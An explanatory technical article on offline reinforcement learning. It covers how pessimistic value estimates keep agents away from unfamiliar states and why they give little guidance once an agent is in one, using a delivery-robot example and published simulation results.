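# Pessimistic value estimates and unfamiliar states: avoiding them and acting cautiously in them

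## Learning from fixed data and meeting an unfamiliar state

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from a fixed record of past experience. The record describes what an earlier driver, doctor or machine did and what happened as a result. The agent doesn't try anything out during training, and its designers deploy it only afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this approach where live trial and error would be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical.

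Any fixed dataset has gaps. An agent that is optimistic about what the data doesn't cover can make serious mistakes, so designers often lower its value estimates where there is little data. These pessimistic estimates give the agent a reason to avoid unfamiliar states. They help much less once the agent is in one, because equally low estimates for every available action give it no basis for choosing among them.

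### A delivery robot and its logs

Coco Robotics' *Autonomy at Coco* describes a fleet of hundreds of wheeled robots that carry food along city pavements. The fleet produces tens of thousands of hours of data a month, which the company plans to turn directly into navigation policies. Shah, Bhorkar and colleagues (2022) worked on a smaller scale in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*. They trained a wheeled robot on 30 hours of logged driving around an office park, then sent it to other places with no further training.

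The robot's state at each moment is the image from its front camera and its GPS position. An action is a steering and throttle command. After each action comes a reward, a number that scores that step. Every step before the goal carried a penalty, whose size depended on what the owner wanted. The team scored the same 30 hours of data separately for staying on pavement, driving on grass, and keeping in the sun, and the resulting robots took visibly different routes. A policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

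The agent receives rewards throughout a trip and usually adds them up with discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. In an invented example, each step on pavement gives a reward of −1 and each step on a lawn gives −5. The robot stands at a corner, and the customer's door is ten steps away by pavement or four across the lawn. With γ at 0.9, the rewards total about −6.5 for the pavement route and −17.2 for the lawn. Each total is a Q-value, the estimated discounted sum of future rewards from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, an operation called argmax, and here it picks the pavement.

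Nobody works these totals out by hand in a real system. A neural network learns them from logged steps, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training pushes the network's estimate towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

or, in words, the reward in the log plus the discounted value of the best action at the next state. The log supplies the reward and the next state. The value of that best next action comes from the network's own current estimates.

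### Why unseen actions look good

The same corner might also have a service alley that no logged trip ever entered. The alley ends at a locked gate, so its true value is very low, say −30, but the network still outputs a value for it, as it would for any input. If that value is −4, argmax picks the alley. The error also spreads to earlier states, making the whole approach to the corner look better than it is. One step before the corner, the training target for continuing along the pavement should be −1 + 0.9 × (−6.5), or about −6.9, but including the alley in the maximum raises it to −4.6.

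Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Even if the network's estimates are not too high on average, taking the maximum selects the ones that are. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), the usual methods for stabilising training, or more data, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

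Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same dataset. One acted in the simulation and produced the data, while the other only learned from the records and did much worse in every trial. An agent that acts tries the actions it overrates, gets poor results and lowers its estimates, but learning from a fixed dataset doesn't allow this correction. Expert data did not solve the problem either. An agent that learned from a million steps by a skilled agent soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

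Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, to do better than the behaviour in its dataset, an agent must answer "what if" questions about actions nobody took. They reproduce an experiment in which performance rose with training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

This problem can arise without a neural network, as Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show with an example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. An agent must choose once among 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first action's reward is 1 with probability 99%, and each of the other 999 has a 1% chance of giving that reward. The dataset holds 10,000 tries of the good action and one try of each bad one. At least one bad action will almost certainly have given a reward of 1 by luck on its only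 try, so its average is 1, while the good action's average is near 0.99. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will therefore nearly always choose a bad one.

The remedy is to judge each action by a lower bound that its true value very probably reaches, given the amount of data. One lucky try supports only a low bound, while 10,000 tries support a bound close to 0.99. Choosing by the lower bound picks the right action almost every time. Buckman and colleagues put the principle this way: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." According to their analysis, guaranteeing good performance without pessimism requires sound estimates for every policy the agent might choose, since one large overestimate is enough to mislead it. A pessimistic agent needs only data that covers one good policy well, though it will pass up some good options that the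 data happens not to show.

In the corner example, a designer might subtract 10 from the alley's estimate because of the lack of data. This uncertainty penalty lowers the estimate from −4 to −14, so the robot keeps to the pavement. Other algorithms get a similar effect by keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the log. Both approaches depend heavily on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents a state or a state-action pair. Steier (2025) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent's coverage is set by whoever collected the data and that the agent cannot improve it. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends delaying deployment until more data is available.

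### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Turning into the alley is an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, because many logged trips pass the corner but none turns in. The middle of the alley is an unfamiliar state, known in the papers as an out-of-distribution (OOD) state. The data contains little or no information about any action there.

The two do their damage at different times. In the standard algorithms, Levine and colleagues explain, training only ever evaluates states that appear in the dataset. Unfamiliar actions get in through the maximum in the equation above and corrupt the training itself. Unfamiliar states do not get in at all, and cause trouble only later, when the robot is out on the street. (Methods that learn a model of the world and train on simulated trips inside it are an exception, since those trips can leave the data.)

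Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, argue that researchers have concentrated on unfamiliar actions and neglected unfamiliar states. The agent isn't trained in those states, so its behaviour there is uncontrolled and may take it even further from the data. They count a state as out of distribution only if the deployed agent can reach it and it has probability zero in the dataset. This definition is hard to apply to a robot with a camera, because almost no image repeats exactly. Shah and colleagues' robot coped with new places, but those places looked like the old one. It seems more useful to treat familiarity as a matter of degree and to call a state unfamiliar when the dataset has little or no coverage of it.

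Mao and colleagues list three ways an agent can end up in an unfamiliar state. The most obvious is by taking an unfamiliar action, as when the robot turns into the alley because training did not correct a bad value estimate. The second is chance in the environment. A wheel may slip off the kerb even when the data cover the robot's state and action well, or the robot may begin the day somewhere no logged trip began. The third is outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a passer-by who picks the robot up and sets it down facing the road.

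Pessimistic estimates directly affect the decision to enter the alley. They can also favour a route where bad luck is less likely to strand the robot, if the data records that kind of luck. They do almost nothing about the passer-by, because none of the robot's choices led to that situation.

Real cases can be harder to classify. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, from GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, describes two delivery robots that hit glass bus shelters two days apart in March. One belonged to Serve Robotics, whose chief executive said that three internal sensors had failed at once and that the glass was difficult to see. The other belonged to Coco, and dull light had made the glass hard for its sensors to detect when a remote operator decided to steer through the shelter. The scene may also look like ordinary open pavement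 to a robot's sensors, in which case nothing marks the state as unfamiliar.

*One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) notes that a deployed policy's trajectories often drift outside the training distribution. This drift can lead to more errors, which cause further drift. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that learns to copy correct actions from a dataset. The policy runs for H steps and errs with probability ε in states like those in the data. One error may carry it into unfamiliar states, where the low error rate no longer holds and it may keep making mistakes until the end. The best possible bound on its total mistakes is H²ε, up to a constant factor. If the agent could instead practise with its own policy and have an expert label the states it reached, the bound would improve to Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, and ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes,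 which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps, and the second is one mistake.

### Two questions and several kinds of caution

Knowing that a pessimistic agent steers away from unfamiliar states while it still can doesn't tell us what it will do if it ends up in one anyway. Buckman and colleagues remark that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimate achieves nothing, since the ranking stays the same. A robot halfway down the alley faces much the same problem, because the penalty is roughly equal for every action.

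We want an agent to act cautiously in an unfamiliar state, but "cautious" has several meanings. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) start with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. The road is more slippery and also looks different, so it is hazardous and unfamiliar at the same time. The natural response is to slow down, but they observed that learning algorithms of the time did not learn to do this. A slow car can still brake or turn a moment later, when it has seen more of the road.

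*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) uses a different standard, under which an action is cautious if it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By that standard, speeding up can be cautious if it gets a car off a level crossing.

Caution can also mean staying close to a baseline policy, an existing policy that the agent can copy. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) tests this in a small grid world. The baseline came from a version of the grid in which one region carried a reward of −5. The experimenters then set that reward to zero and changed how movement worked. An agent that stayed close to the baseline still avoided the region, while an agent not tied to the baseline did not. The avoidance had no benefit here because the penalty was gone, but it would have been useful if the danger had remained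 and the agent could no longer see it.

Some researchers train policies to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones, an approach called state correction. For the robot in the alley, this would mean reversing to the corner. Reversing is harmless when the alley is empty, but it may be the worst move available on a road with traffic coming up behind.

Most people would probably want a slow machine on a pavement to stop before trying anything else, and stopping is the obvious fallback when the agent should not trust its own estimates. On 15 January 2026 a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stood on the tracks for about 15 minutes, according to a witness in Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). Fox Business' *SEE IT* described the robot as stalled, which suggests a breakdown rather than a chosen stop. The accident is therefore weak evidence against stopping as a rule, but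 the safety of a stationary robot still depends on where it stands.

The remaining option is to ask for help. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Zhou (2025), Coco's chief AI scientist, concedes that video from past trips does not directly teach decision-making in unseen scenarios, and describes remote operators who step in when a robot meets an uncertain or ambiguous situation. This works only if an operator is free, notices the problem and judges it correctly, and the robot still has to do something in the meantime. In the bus shelter incident, an operator was available but misjudged the situation. In Miami, a delivery driver phoned the company to say where the robot was standing, but the train came within minutes.

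## What pessimistic values tell an agent before and after it arrives

A robot waiting for an operator can rely only on its training. For a pessimistic agent, that means relying on a set of lowered value estimates. A small invented example shows how much those estimates help.

The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot stands in a familiar state s. It can take a detour worth 5, or a shortcut that pays 1 at once and leads to a state u that no logged trip ever visited. Because the data contains nothing about u, the training method scores every action there at −10. The shortcut's score is then

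1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

and argmax picks the detour. A gust of wind now pushes the robot into u anyway. It can brake, carry on or swerve, and the true values of these actions are 2, 8 and −50. The robot's own estimates are −10 for all three. The number that kept it out of u a moment ago doesn't separate the best action from a disaster.

### Where the low scores come from

Researchers have several ways of producing such scores, and they leave the robot in different positions once it reaches u. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse one called pessimistic value iteration. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it goes through the same routine:

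1. For every state and action, it estimates from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty, which is larger where the data is thinner.
3. It raises any negative result to zero, and cuts any result that exceeds the number of steps left down to that number.
4. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and uses that result as the state's value when it moves back a step.

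Agents that learn by trial and error often add a bonus for uncertainty, which leads them to unfamiliar states. Jin and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which must be large enough to exceed the error of every estimate at once, with high probability. In the simplest case, the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair, and the penalty reduces to β/√(N + 1), where β is a constant and N is the number of times the pair occurs in the data at that step. The penalty is β for a pair that never occurs and β/10 for one that occurs 99 times.

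The third step of the routine raises negative estimates to zero. The result is still a valid lower bound, because no reward is negative and so no true total can be below zero, but this step can erase the ranking of the actions. Suppose seven steps remain and the estimates for three actions are 3, 5.5 and 1. A penalty of 2 turns these into 1, 3.5 and −1, the −1 is raised to 0, and the second action still has the highest estimate. A penalty of 6 gives −3, −0.5 and −5, which all become 0. If the algorithm keeps separate entries, a tie is certain in a state that is missing from the data, because the estimate for each action starts at 0, the penalty lowers it to −β, and the third step raises it back to 0.

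*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds pessimism into a simulated world. The agent first learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A detector then classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. In the theory, a pair is known only if the model's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to be within a set distance of the true ones. In the experiments, the team trained an ensemble of four networks on the same data from different starting points, and treated a pair as unknown when any two networks' predictions were too far apart.

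In the altered world, every unknown pair always leads to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ there at every step. A planning algorithm then searches this world for the best policy. With κ at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, staying in HALT forever gives a total discounted reward of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, which is one way to get the scores in the example.

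This works well for keeping agents out of trouble. Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated bodies that walk, run or hop, with five datasets for each. It had the best average result in 12 of the 20 combinations, and the next best method led in five. They also tested a version that planned in the learned model without the detector or HALT. It often did well at first, but its performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, because errors in the model made bad behaviour look good and the policy had learned that behaviour.

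Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither a model of the world nor a measure of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training objective. For a state s from the data, one version of the term is

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the logged actions ]

where the sum runs over all actions and α sets the strength. Training makes this term small. That pushes down the actions with the highest current estimates and pushes up the actions in the log. At the street corner from the earlier example, the network's estimates were −6.5 for the pavement, −17.2 for the lawn and −4 for the alley that no trip had entered. If 90% of logged trips took the pavement and 10% the lawn, the term pushes the alley down with a force of about 0.92α and the pavement up with about 0.82α.

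Kumar and colleagues deliberately apply the penalty only at states in the data, because unseen states play no part in ordinary training. CQL would therefore lower the shortcut's value at s if the log rarely or never contains that action, but it would not give u a score of −10 or any other score a designer chose. The robot would stay out of u because the shortcut is unfamiliar, whatever value the network outputs for u.

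### What a larger penalty changes

A designer who worries about u might lower its scores from −10 to −1,000. The shortcut's score then drops from −8 to −899, so the detour scores higher by 904 instead of 13. The lower scores don't help the agent choose an action in u, because the three actions still tie, now at −1,000.

The same holds when the actions are not tied. As with the whole policies that Buckman and colleagues discuss, subtracting a constant c from every score leaves the ranking as it was:

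argmax over a of [Q(u, a) − c] = argmax over a of Q(u, a)

If the robot had the true values 2, 8 and −50, a penalty of 1,000 would turn them into −998, −992 and −1,050, and the robot would still carry on. A uniform penalty therefore leaves the order of the values unchanged, including any ties. The tie in the example arises because the method replaces the estimates with a single number, as HALT does, or cuts them off at zero, as Jin and colleagues do.

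Even at s, most of the extra penalty doesn't affect the agent's choice. The detour wins once the score for u falls below about 4.4, since 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 is roughly 5. The size of the penalty matters again when the agent may end up in u by chance, because a larger penalty then makes it keep farther away from unfamiliar states. Suppose the detour carries a 1% risk of a gust into u, and a longer route worth 4 carries none. With u at −10, and ignoring the discount on that one step, the detour is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−10) = 4.85, and the robot takes it. With u at −100, the detour is worth 3.95, and the robot takes the longer route.

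The tests in *MOReL* are consistent with this. On the simulated tasks, the size of the penalty made little difference as long as it wasn't a bonus. On the one-legged hopper, the team set the penalty to zero and ended each simulated run at the first unknown pair. The best detector setting then gave a return of about 3,600, against 2,800 for planning without any safeguard. The threshold for labelling a pair unknown mattered much more than the size of the penalty. The strictest setting, which labelled the most pairs unknown, reduced the return to about 2,100.

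These tasks mostly reward forward movement, so an agent already loses reward by ending a trip early. Kidambi and colleagues leave open what would happen in other tasks, and the result probably would not hold for the delivery robot. Each step subtracts at least 1 from that robot's total, and the pavement route totals −6.5. If entering an unfamiliar state ended the trip with no further penalty, stepping into the alley would have a higher estimated value than delivering the food.

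### Inside the unfamiliar state

What the robot does in u depends on how its scores were computed. If they are exactly equal, the values don't determine its action. Many programs return the first of the tied actions, so the robot brakes if the programmer listed braking first. Others choose at random. Jin and colleagues define the policy as any one that maximises the estimated value, so their definition permits every action in a tied state.

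Choosing at random among the three actions in u is worth (2 + 8 − 50)/3, or about −13, which is far worse than always braking. The value of the shortcut depends on what the robot would do in u. If it would carry on, the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, and avoiding it was a mistake. If it would always brake, the shortcut is worth 2.8, and the detour is still better. If it would choose at random, the shortcut is worth about −11. The pessimistic score of −8 was too low for a robot that knows to carry on and slightly too high for one that chooses at random.

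In other designs the scores are low but not quite equal, and whatever differences remain make the choice. The formal definition of the altered world in *MOReL* sends an unknown pair to HALT but lets the agent collect the ordinary reward on the way. If every action in u is unknown, then

Q(u, a) = r(u, a) − 0.9 × κ/(1 − 0.9) = r(u, a) − 9κ

and the action with the highest immediate reward wins. Suppose braking pays −1 because it loses time, carrying on pays 1, and swerving pays 2 because the robot briefly gets closer to the customer's door. With κ at 1 the scores are −10, −8 and −7, and the robot swerves.

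The paper isn't consistent on this point. The sentence just below the definition gives unknown pairs −κ, so every action in u scores −10κ and they all tie. The proof of the main theorem uses the same rule, and in the experiments the team ended each simulated trip at the first unknown pair, with a large negative reward. A robot programmed from the formula and one programmed from the sentence would behave alike at s, where the shortcut scores −5.3 or −8, lower than the detour either way. In u, the first robot would swerve and the second would follow its tie-breaking rule.

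A recent method relies even more on the immediate reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to give each transition a number, called its energy, which is low for transitions like those in the data. Where even the most plausible next state has a high energy, the method ends the simulated trip early. In the version the paper analyses mathematically, the value of such a state-action pair is just its immediate reward. The three actions in u would score −1, 1 and 2, and the robot would swerve again. On standard simulated tasks, the full method averaged 80.8 points, against 80.0 for the best rival, so good benchmark results are compatible with this rule.

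Choosing by immediate reward can favour gentle actions if the reward function immediately penalises speed or passing close to people. But most of the harm from a swerve comes a step or more later, and these methods replace that part of the value with a constant. The rule also assumes that the immediate rewards in u are known. Kidambi and colleagues assume a known reward function, but a robot that had to learn its rewards from the log would be guessing at these too.

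With CQL there may be no low scores in u. Training applies the penalty and improves the policy only at states in the data, so the value network and the policy network both extrapolate in u. The value network might output 3 for braking, −2 for carrying on and 12 for swerving. These numbers are neither tied nor pessimistic, and training never checked them. The extrapolation can turn out well, for instance if u resembles a street where braking was right, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Dealing with the Unknown* that agents may behave unpredictably in such states. MOReL can have the same problem. Its policy is also a neural network, and because the simulated trips stop at the first unknown pair, the network isn't trained on states beyond it.

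The formal guarantees don't settle the choice of action in u either. Jin and colleagues bound the agent's loss by twice the uncertainty summed along the best policy's path, so the bound is large if that path starts in u. Kumar and colleagues' lower bounds hold only for states in the data. The main theorem in *MOReL* allows for the largest possible loss from the first unknown state-action pair onwards.

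### What would put the actions in order

A ranking of actions is worth following only if the estimates behind it differ between actions for some reason connected with u. One way to get such a ranking is to keep several models that all fit the data and score each action by the lowest value any of them predicts. Suppose three models predict values of 1, 2 and 3 for braking, −40, 8 and 10 for carrying on, and about −50 each for swerving. The lowest values are 1, −40 and about −50, so the robot brakes. Carrying on is truly worth 8 and braking only 2, so the robot gives up 6 by braking.

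Averaging the predictions would also favour braking here, since braking averages 2 and carrying on averages about −7. The two rules would give different results if the lowest prediction for carrying on were −10 instead of −40. Carrying on would then have the higher average, about 2.7, but its worst case would still be well below braking's.

The formal version of this idea is the robust Markov decision process, a decision problem where the rules governing the next state are uncertain. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the robust value of an action as its lowest expected total reward over a set of possible rules. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) explains that if the set contains the true rules with a given probability, then the agent's true expected reward is at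 least the robust value with at least that probability.

How much a worst-case value tells an agent depends on the set of models considered. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) uses a set of models that stay close to the best-fitting one on the state-action pairs in the data. The paper contrasts this with MOReL, which changes the rewards rather than the worst-case dynamics. But closeness on the data rules out very little about what happens in u, so the set may include a model in which braking is as disastrous as swerving. In that case, the two actions would again have the same worst-case value.

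*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that a standard form of pessimism, which gives every state-action pair outside the dataset the lowest possible reward, corresponds to a robust decision problem with an artificial absorbing state much like HALT. Taking the worst case over every model the data doesn't rule out is therefore no better than a flat penalty. To do better, the models have to agree on something about u, for instance that a braking robot stops within a metre or two on almost any surface.

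That agreement has to come from assumptions about how familiar places resemble unfamiliar ones. Kidambi and colleagues give an example in which no such assumption helps. The agent has to walk along a row of states with three actions in each. Between the first state and the last, the right action never appears in the data, and nothing distinguishes it from the other missing actions. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy reaches the end in about 30 steps, while any policy learned from the data alone needs at least 400 on average in the worst case. Steier makes the more general point that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the data never covers what the best policy would do.

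On real streets, unlike in this row of states, braking in one place has a lot in common with braking in another. The general penalty formula in Jin and colleagues can use such similarities. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features, and the penalty is smaller when the data contains many pairs with similar features. If braking in u shares most of its features with braking elsewhere, it gets a smaller penalty than swerving does, which can change which action scores highest. The benefit disappears if the penalties are so large that every score ends up at zero.

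MOReL's detector can also rank the actions in u, provided that at least one counts as known. It labels state-action pairs, so if the model predicts braking reliably on a strange street, braking may avoid HALT while the other two actions still lead there. Kidambi's team suggests that descriptions based on physics could extend such guarantees further from the data. When every action is unknown, though, the detector gives them all the same label and discards the four networks' separate predictions for braking and swerving, which might have been useful.

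There is a serious objection to using those predictions directly. Fang and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ensemble is a valid measure of error only near the data. Further away, the predictions can degenerate, so their method cuts trips short there instead of applying a graded penalty. If they are right, four networks might all predict that swerving is safe only because they extrapolate in the same way. Even the worst case over the four would then clearly favor swerving, without evidence that it is safe.

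Worst-case scores can also be too low. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many methods choose the worst case separately for each state-action pair, which makes them overly conservative in complex problems. Such a method might score braking as if the road were icy and swerving as if it were dry enough for the wheels to grip and tip the robot over, even though the road can't be both. Requiring the worst case to be consistent across actions would raise some of the scores and could change which action ranks highest.

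### Known danger and ignorance

Another state, k, is well covered by the data, and most of the logged trips through it ended badly. The estimated values in k are −10 for braking, −30 for carrying on and −50 for swerving. A state is worth as much as its best action, so k is worth −10, the same as u.

While the robot is still at s, it makes sense to treat k and u alike, because it should avoid both. Once it has arrived, the two states call for different responses. In k it should brake at once, and an operator may have little to add. If it is in u, its estimates are no help, but calling an operator or taking a moment to look around could help a great deal.

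The robot can't tell from the value alone which situation it is in. A rule that hands over control whenever the best score falls below −5 would trigger in both states. With CQL, the same rule might not trigger in u, because the network wasn't trained on u and could score swerving there at 12. Zeros in pessimistic value iteration are also ambiguous, because an action can get a zero either when the data show it is worthless or when it never appears in the data.

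To tell the two apart, the agent needs a second number that measures familiarity. Most of the methods above already compute one: Jin and colleagues' penalty, the disagreement between MOReL's networks, and Fang and colleagues' energy. During training, each method folds this measure into the values or uses it to cut trips short. A designer could also keep it and have the deployed robot check it at every step. In k, the measure would indicate plenty of data, and the robot would follow its estimates even though they are low. In u, it would indicate that the estimates mean little.

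CQL has no such detector. Kumar and colleagues observe that offline methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally performed poorly because they need very accurate estimates. An alarm on the robot would need that accuracy too, and it could also go off when the robot is in no difficulty. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector labels a state-action pair unknown whenever nobody can guarantee the model's accuracy there, even if the model's prediction is right. Even an alarm that never made a mistake would only distinguish u from k, without ranking braking above swerving.

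## Simulated control: how trained agents behave near and beyond their data

The robot's values in u and k were invented. Researchers have trained real value networks and policies on fixed datasets, mostly for simulated robots, and measured how the agents behaved. The results support the claim that pessimism keeps agents near their data. They are less clear about agents that have already left the data, and some suggest that learned values can still be useful there.

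### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

If pessimism alone keeps an agent near its data, the agent should stay there even when its reward is useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms and scored them on the true reward.

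On two datasets for the one-legged hopper, ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, did better when trained with a wrong reward than with the true one. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the hopper falls. The first dataset records a random policy that stayed up for 22 steps on average. When ATAC was trained on this data with the true reward, the hopper lasted 79 steps. With the reward reversed, so that staying up and moving forward were penalised, it lasted 959. The second dataset came from a partly trained policy that stayed up for 457 steps. On this data, ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100. With a reward of zero everywhere, it scored 94 and the hopper lasted almost the full 1,000 steps.

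Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct", meaning an incentive to stay within the data over the long term. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of collecting as much of the given reward as possible without ever visiting a state-action pair missing from the data. If the reward is zero everywhere, the only remaining requirement is to avoid those missing pairs.

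Reversing the reward need not make the hopper fall. Suppose every step upright gives −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so staying up forever totals −10. Suppose also that the data contains no states after a fall, and that the training method values those states at −20. Falling at once then totals −20 and falling after ten steps totals about −13.5, so staying up is still best. If the method valued those states at only −5, falling at once would be best. To keep an agent inside the data, the pessimistic value must be lower than the worst total reward the agent could get by staying there.

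Staying inside the data only helps if the data mostly shows good behaviour. In the hopper datasets, the longer runs are the better ones, because a run stops when the hopper falls. Li and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, using the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues. Every recorded trip that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Trained with each of three wrong rewards, the agent learned the same policy, which reached the key. An agent that imitated the recorded actions failed, because some of those actions led to places where the recordings ended.

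The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is a useful contrast because all its recorded runs last exactly 1,000 steps. On data from a partly trained policy, ATAC scored 51 with the true reward and between 41 and 43 with the wrong ones. The recorded behaviour scored 41, so the agents trained with the wrong rewards had apparently stayed close to it, even though it wasn't very good.

The experimenters also decided what would be unfamiliar to the agents. In the original hopper and walker datasets, the last step of a failed run records the fall. The team deleted those steps before training with wrong rewards, because an agent could otherwise fall and still stay within the data. In the earlier example's terms, they turned a known danger, k, into an unknown state, u. The agents then had no evidence that falling was bad, and avoided it because it was missing from the data.

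A designer could use this deliberately, by deleting whatever the agent should avoid. Li and colleagues tried it on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour. They removed every step with a cost and trained as usual on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets, counting one where it landed exactly on the limit. The best specialised safety method for each dataset, which was trained on the full data and given the limit, stayed within it on seven. Removing dangerous states from the data does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them, however. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, and the team suspects that those datasets make a safe policy hard to learn.

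CQL appears to lack the effect, though the wrong rewards may not explain its low scores. On data from a partly trained two-legged walker, it scored 81 with the true reward and the original data, and between 1 and 15 with the wrong rewards. But with the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored only 2, whereas ATAC's score barely changed. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of a run.

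Tuning also helped the wrong-reward agents a little. The team tried up to four settings for each agent, mostly different strengths of pessimism, and kept the one with the best true score. This selection can't explain how a hopper trained against its own goal stays up for 959 steps, but it probably makes the average results look somewhat better than they would in a real application, where there is no true reward to guide the choice.

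The theorem behind these results bounds the chance that the agent moves outside the data when it starts from the task's ordinary starting states, so it does not apply to a robot that a passer-by has set down in the road. It also assumes that the data covers everything the best policy would do.

### Errors at the states an agent actually reaches

Researchers often blame poor offline results on bad value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, examined another possible cause, which is that the policy acts badly at states it meets only after training. They measured a policy's error at a state s as

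(π(s) − π*(s))²

where π(s) is the policy's action and π*(s) is the action of an expert policy. They averaged this over three sets of states. Training error covers the states the policy learned from, and validation error covers the 5% of recorded trajectories that the team held back. Evaluation error covers the states that the policy reaches when it runs in the simulation.

The team first trained agents offline with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that learns values without evaluating actions missing from the data. They then let the agents continue learning by acting. The six tasks included a four-legged robot in mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen and a dexterous hand. In many of them, the further training reduced the evaluation error while the other two errors stayed flat. Of the three, evaluation error best predicted performance.

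Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can for familiar states. On this view, much of the remaining difference between agents comes from how they act in unfamiliar ones, which very few training methods explicitly control. The evidence fits this view, but mistakes compound once a policy drifts away from its data, so a high evaluation error is partly a result of poor performance as well as a cause. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure counts an equally good alternative to the expert's action as an error.

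One of their side experiments avoids some of this difficulty. They trained two agents to imitate the same maze data, giving one the robot's position as x and y coordinates and the other the same information with each coordinate encoded as 32 smooth step functions. The two agents had nearly identical training and validation errors, but the second had a much lower evaluation error and performed far better. Two policies can therefore agree almost perfectly on the data and behave differently beyond it, just because of how the input is encoded.

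### Using learned values on the spot

Park and colleagues also tried to improve the policy's actions while the agent was running. In their first method, the policy proposes an action a, and the agent shifts it in the direction that most increases the learned Q-value:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here ∇ₐQ is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes, and β sets the size of the shift. If the policy proposes a steering command of 0.5, where the slope is −2, and β is 0.1, the agent steers at 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.3. The value network stays frozen. The second method also keeps it frozen but retrains the policy on the states the agent encounters, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

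Both methods improved performance on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. If the learned values were pure noise at the states the agent meets in deployment, following their gradient should have made actions worse about as often as better. The gains are therefore evidence against the claim that learned values give no useful guidance outside the data.

A flat penalty still gives the agent no basis for choosing among the actions in u when they all have the same value. The useful information was in the shape of the value function, which IQL does not flatten by penalizing unfamiliar states.

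Park and colleagues don't measure how far outside the data those states were, but the set-up suggests that many were close. The agents ran in the same simulated environments that had produced their data, with the same bodies and tasks. An ant-like robot that takes a corner of a familiar maze slightly too wide is in a new state, but the value of turning back towards the corridor is easy to extrapolate from nearby states in the data. A delivery robot on its first railway crossing has no nearby states in its data to extrapolate from.

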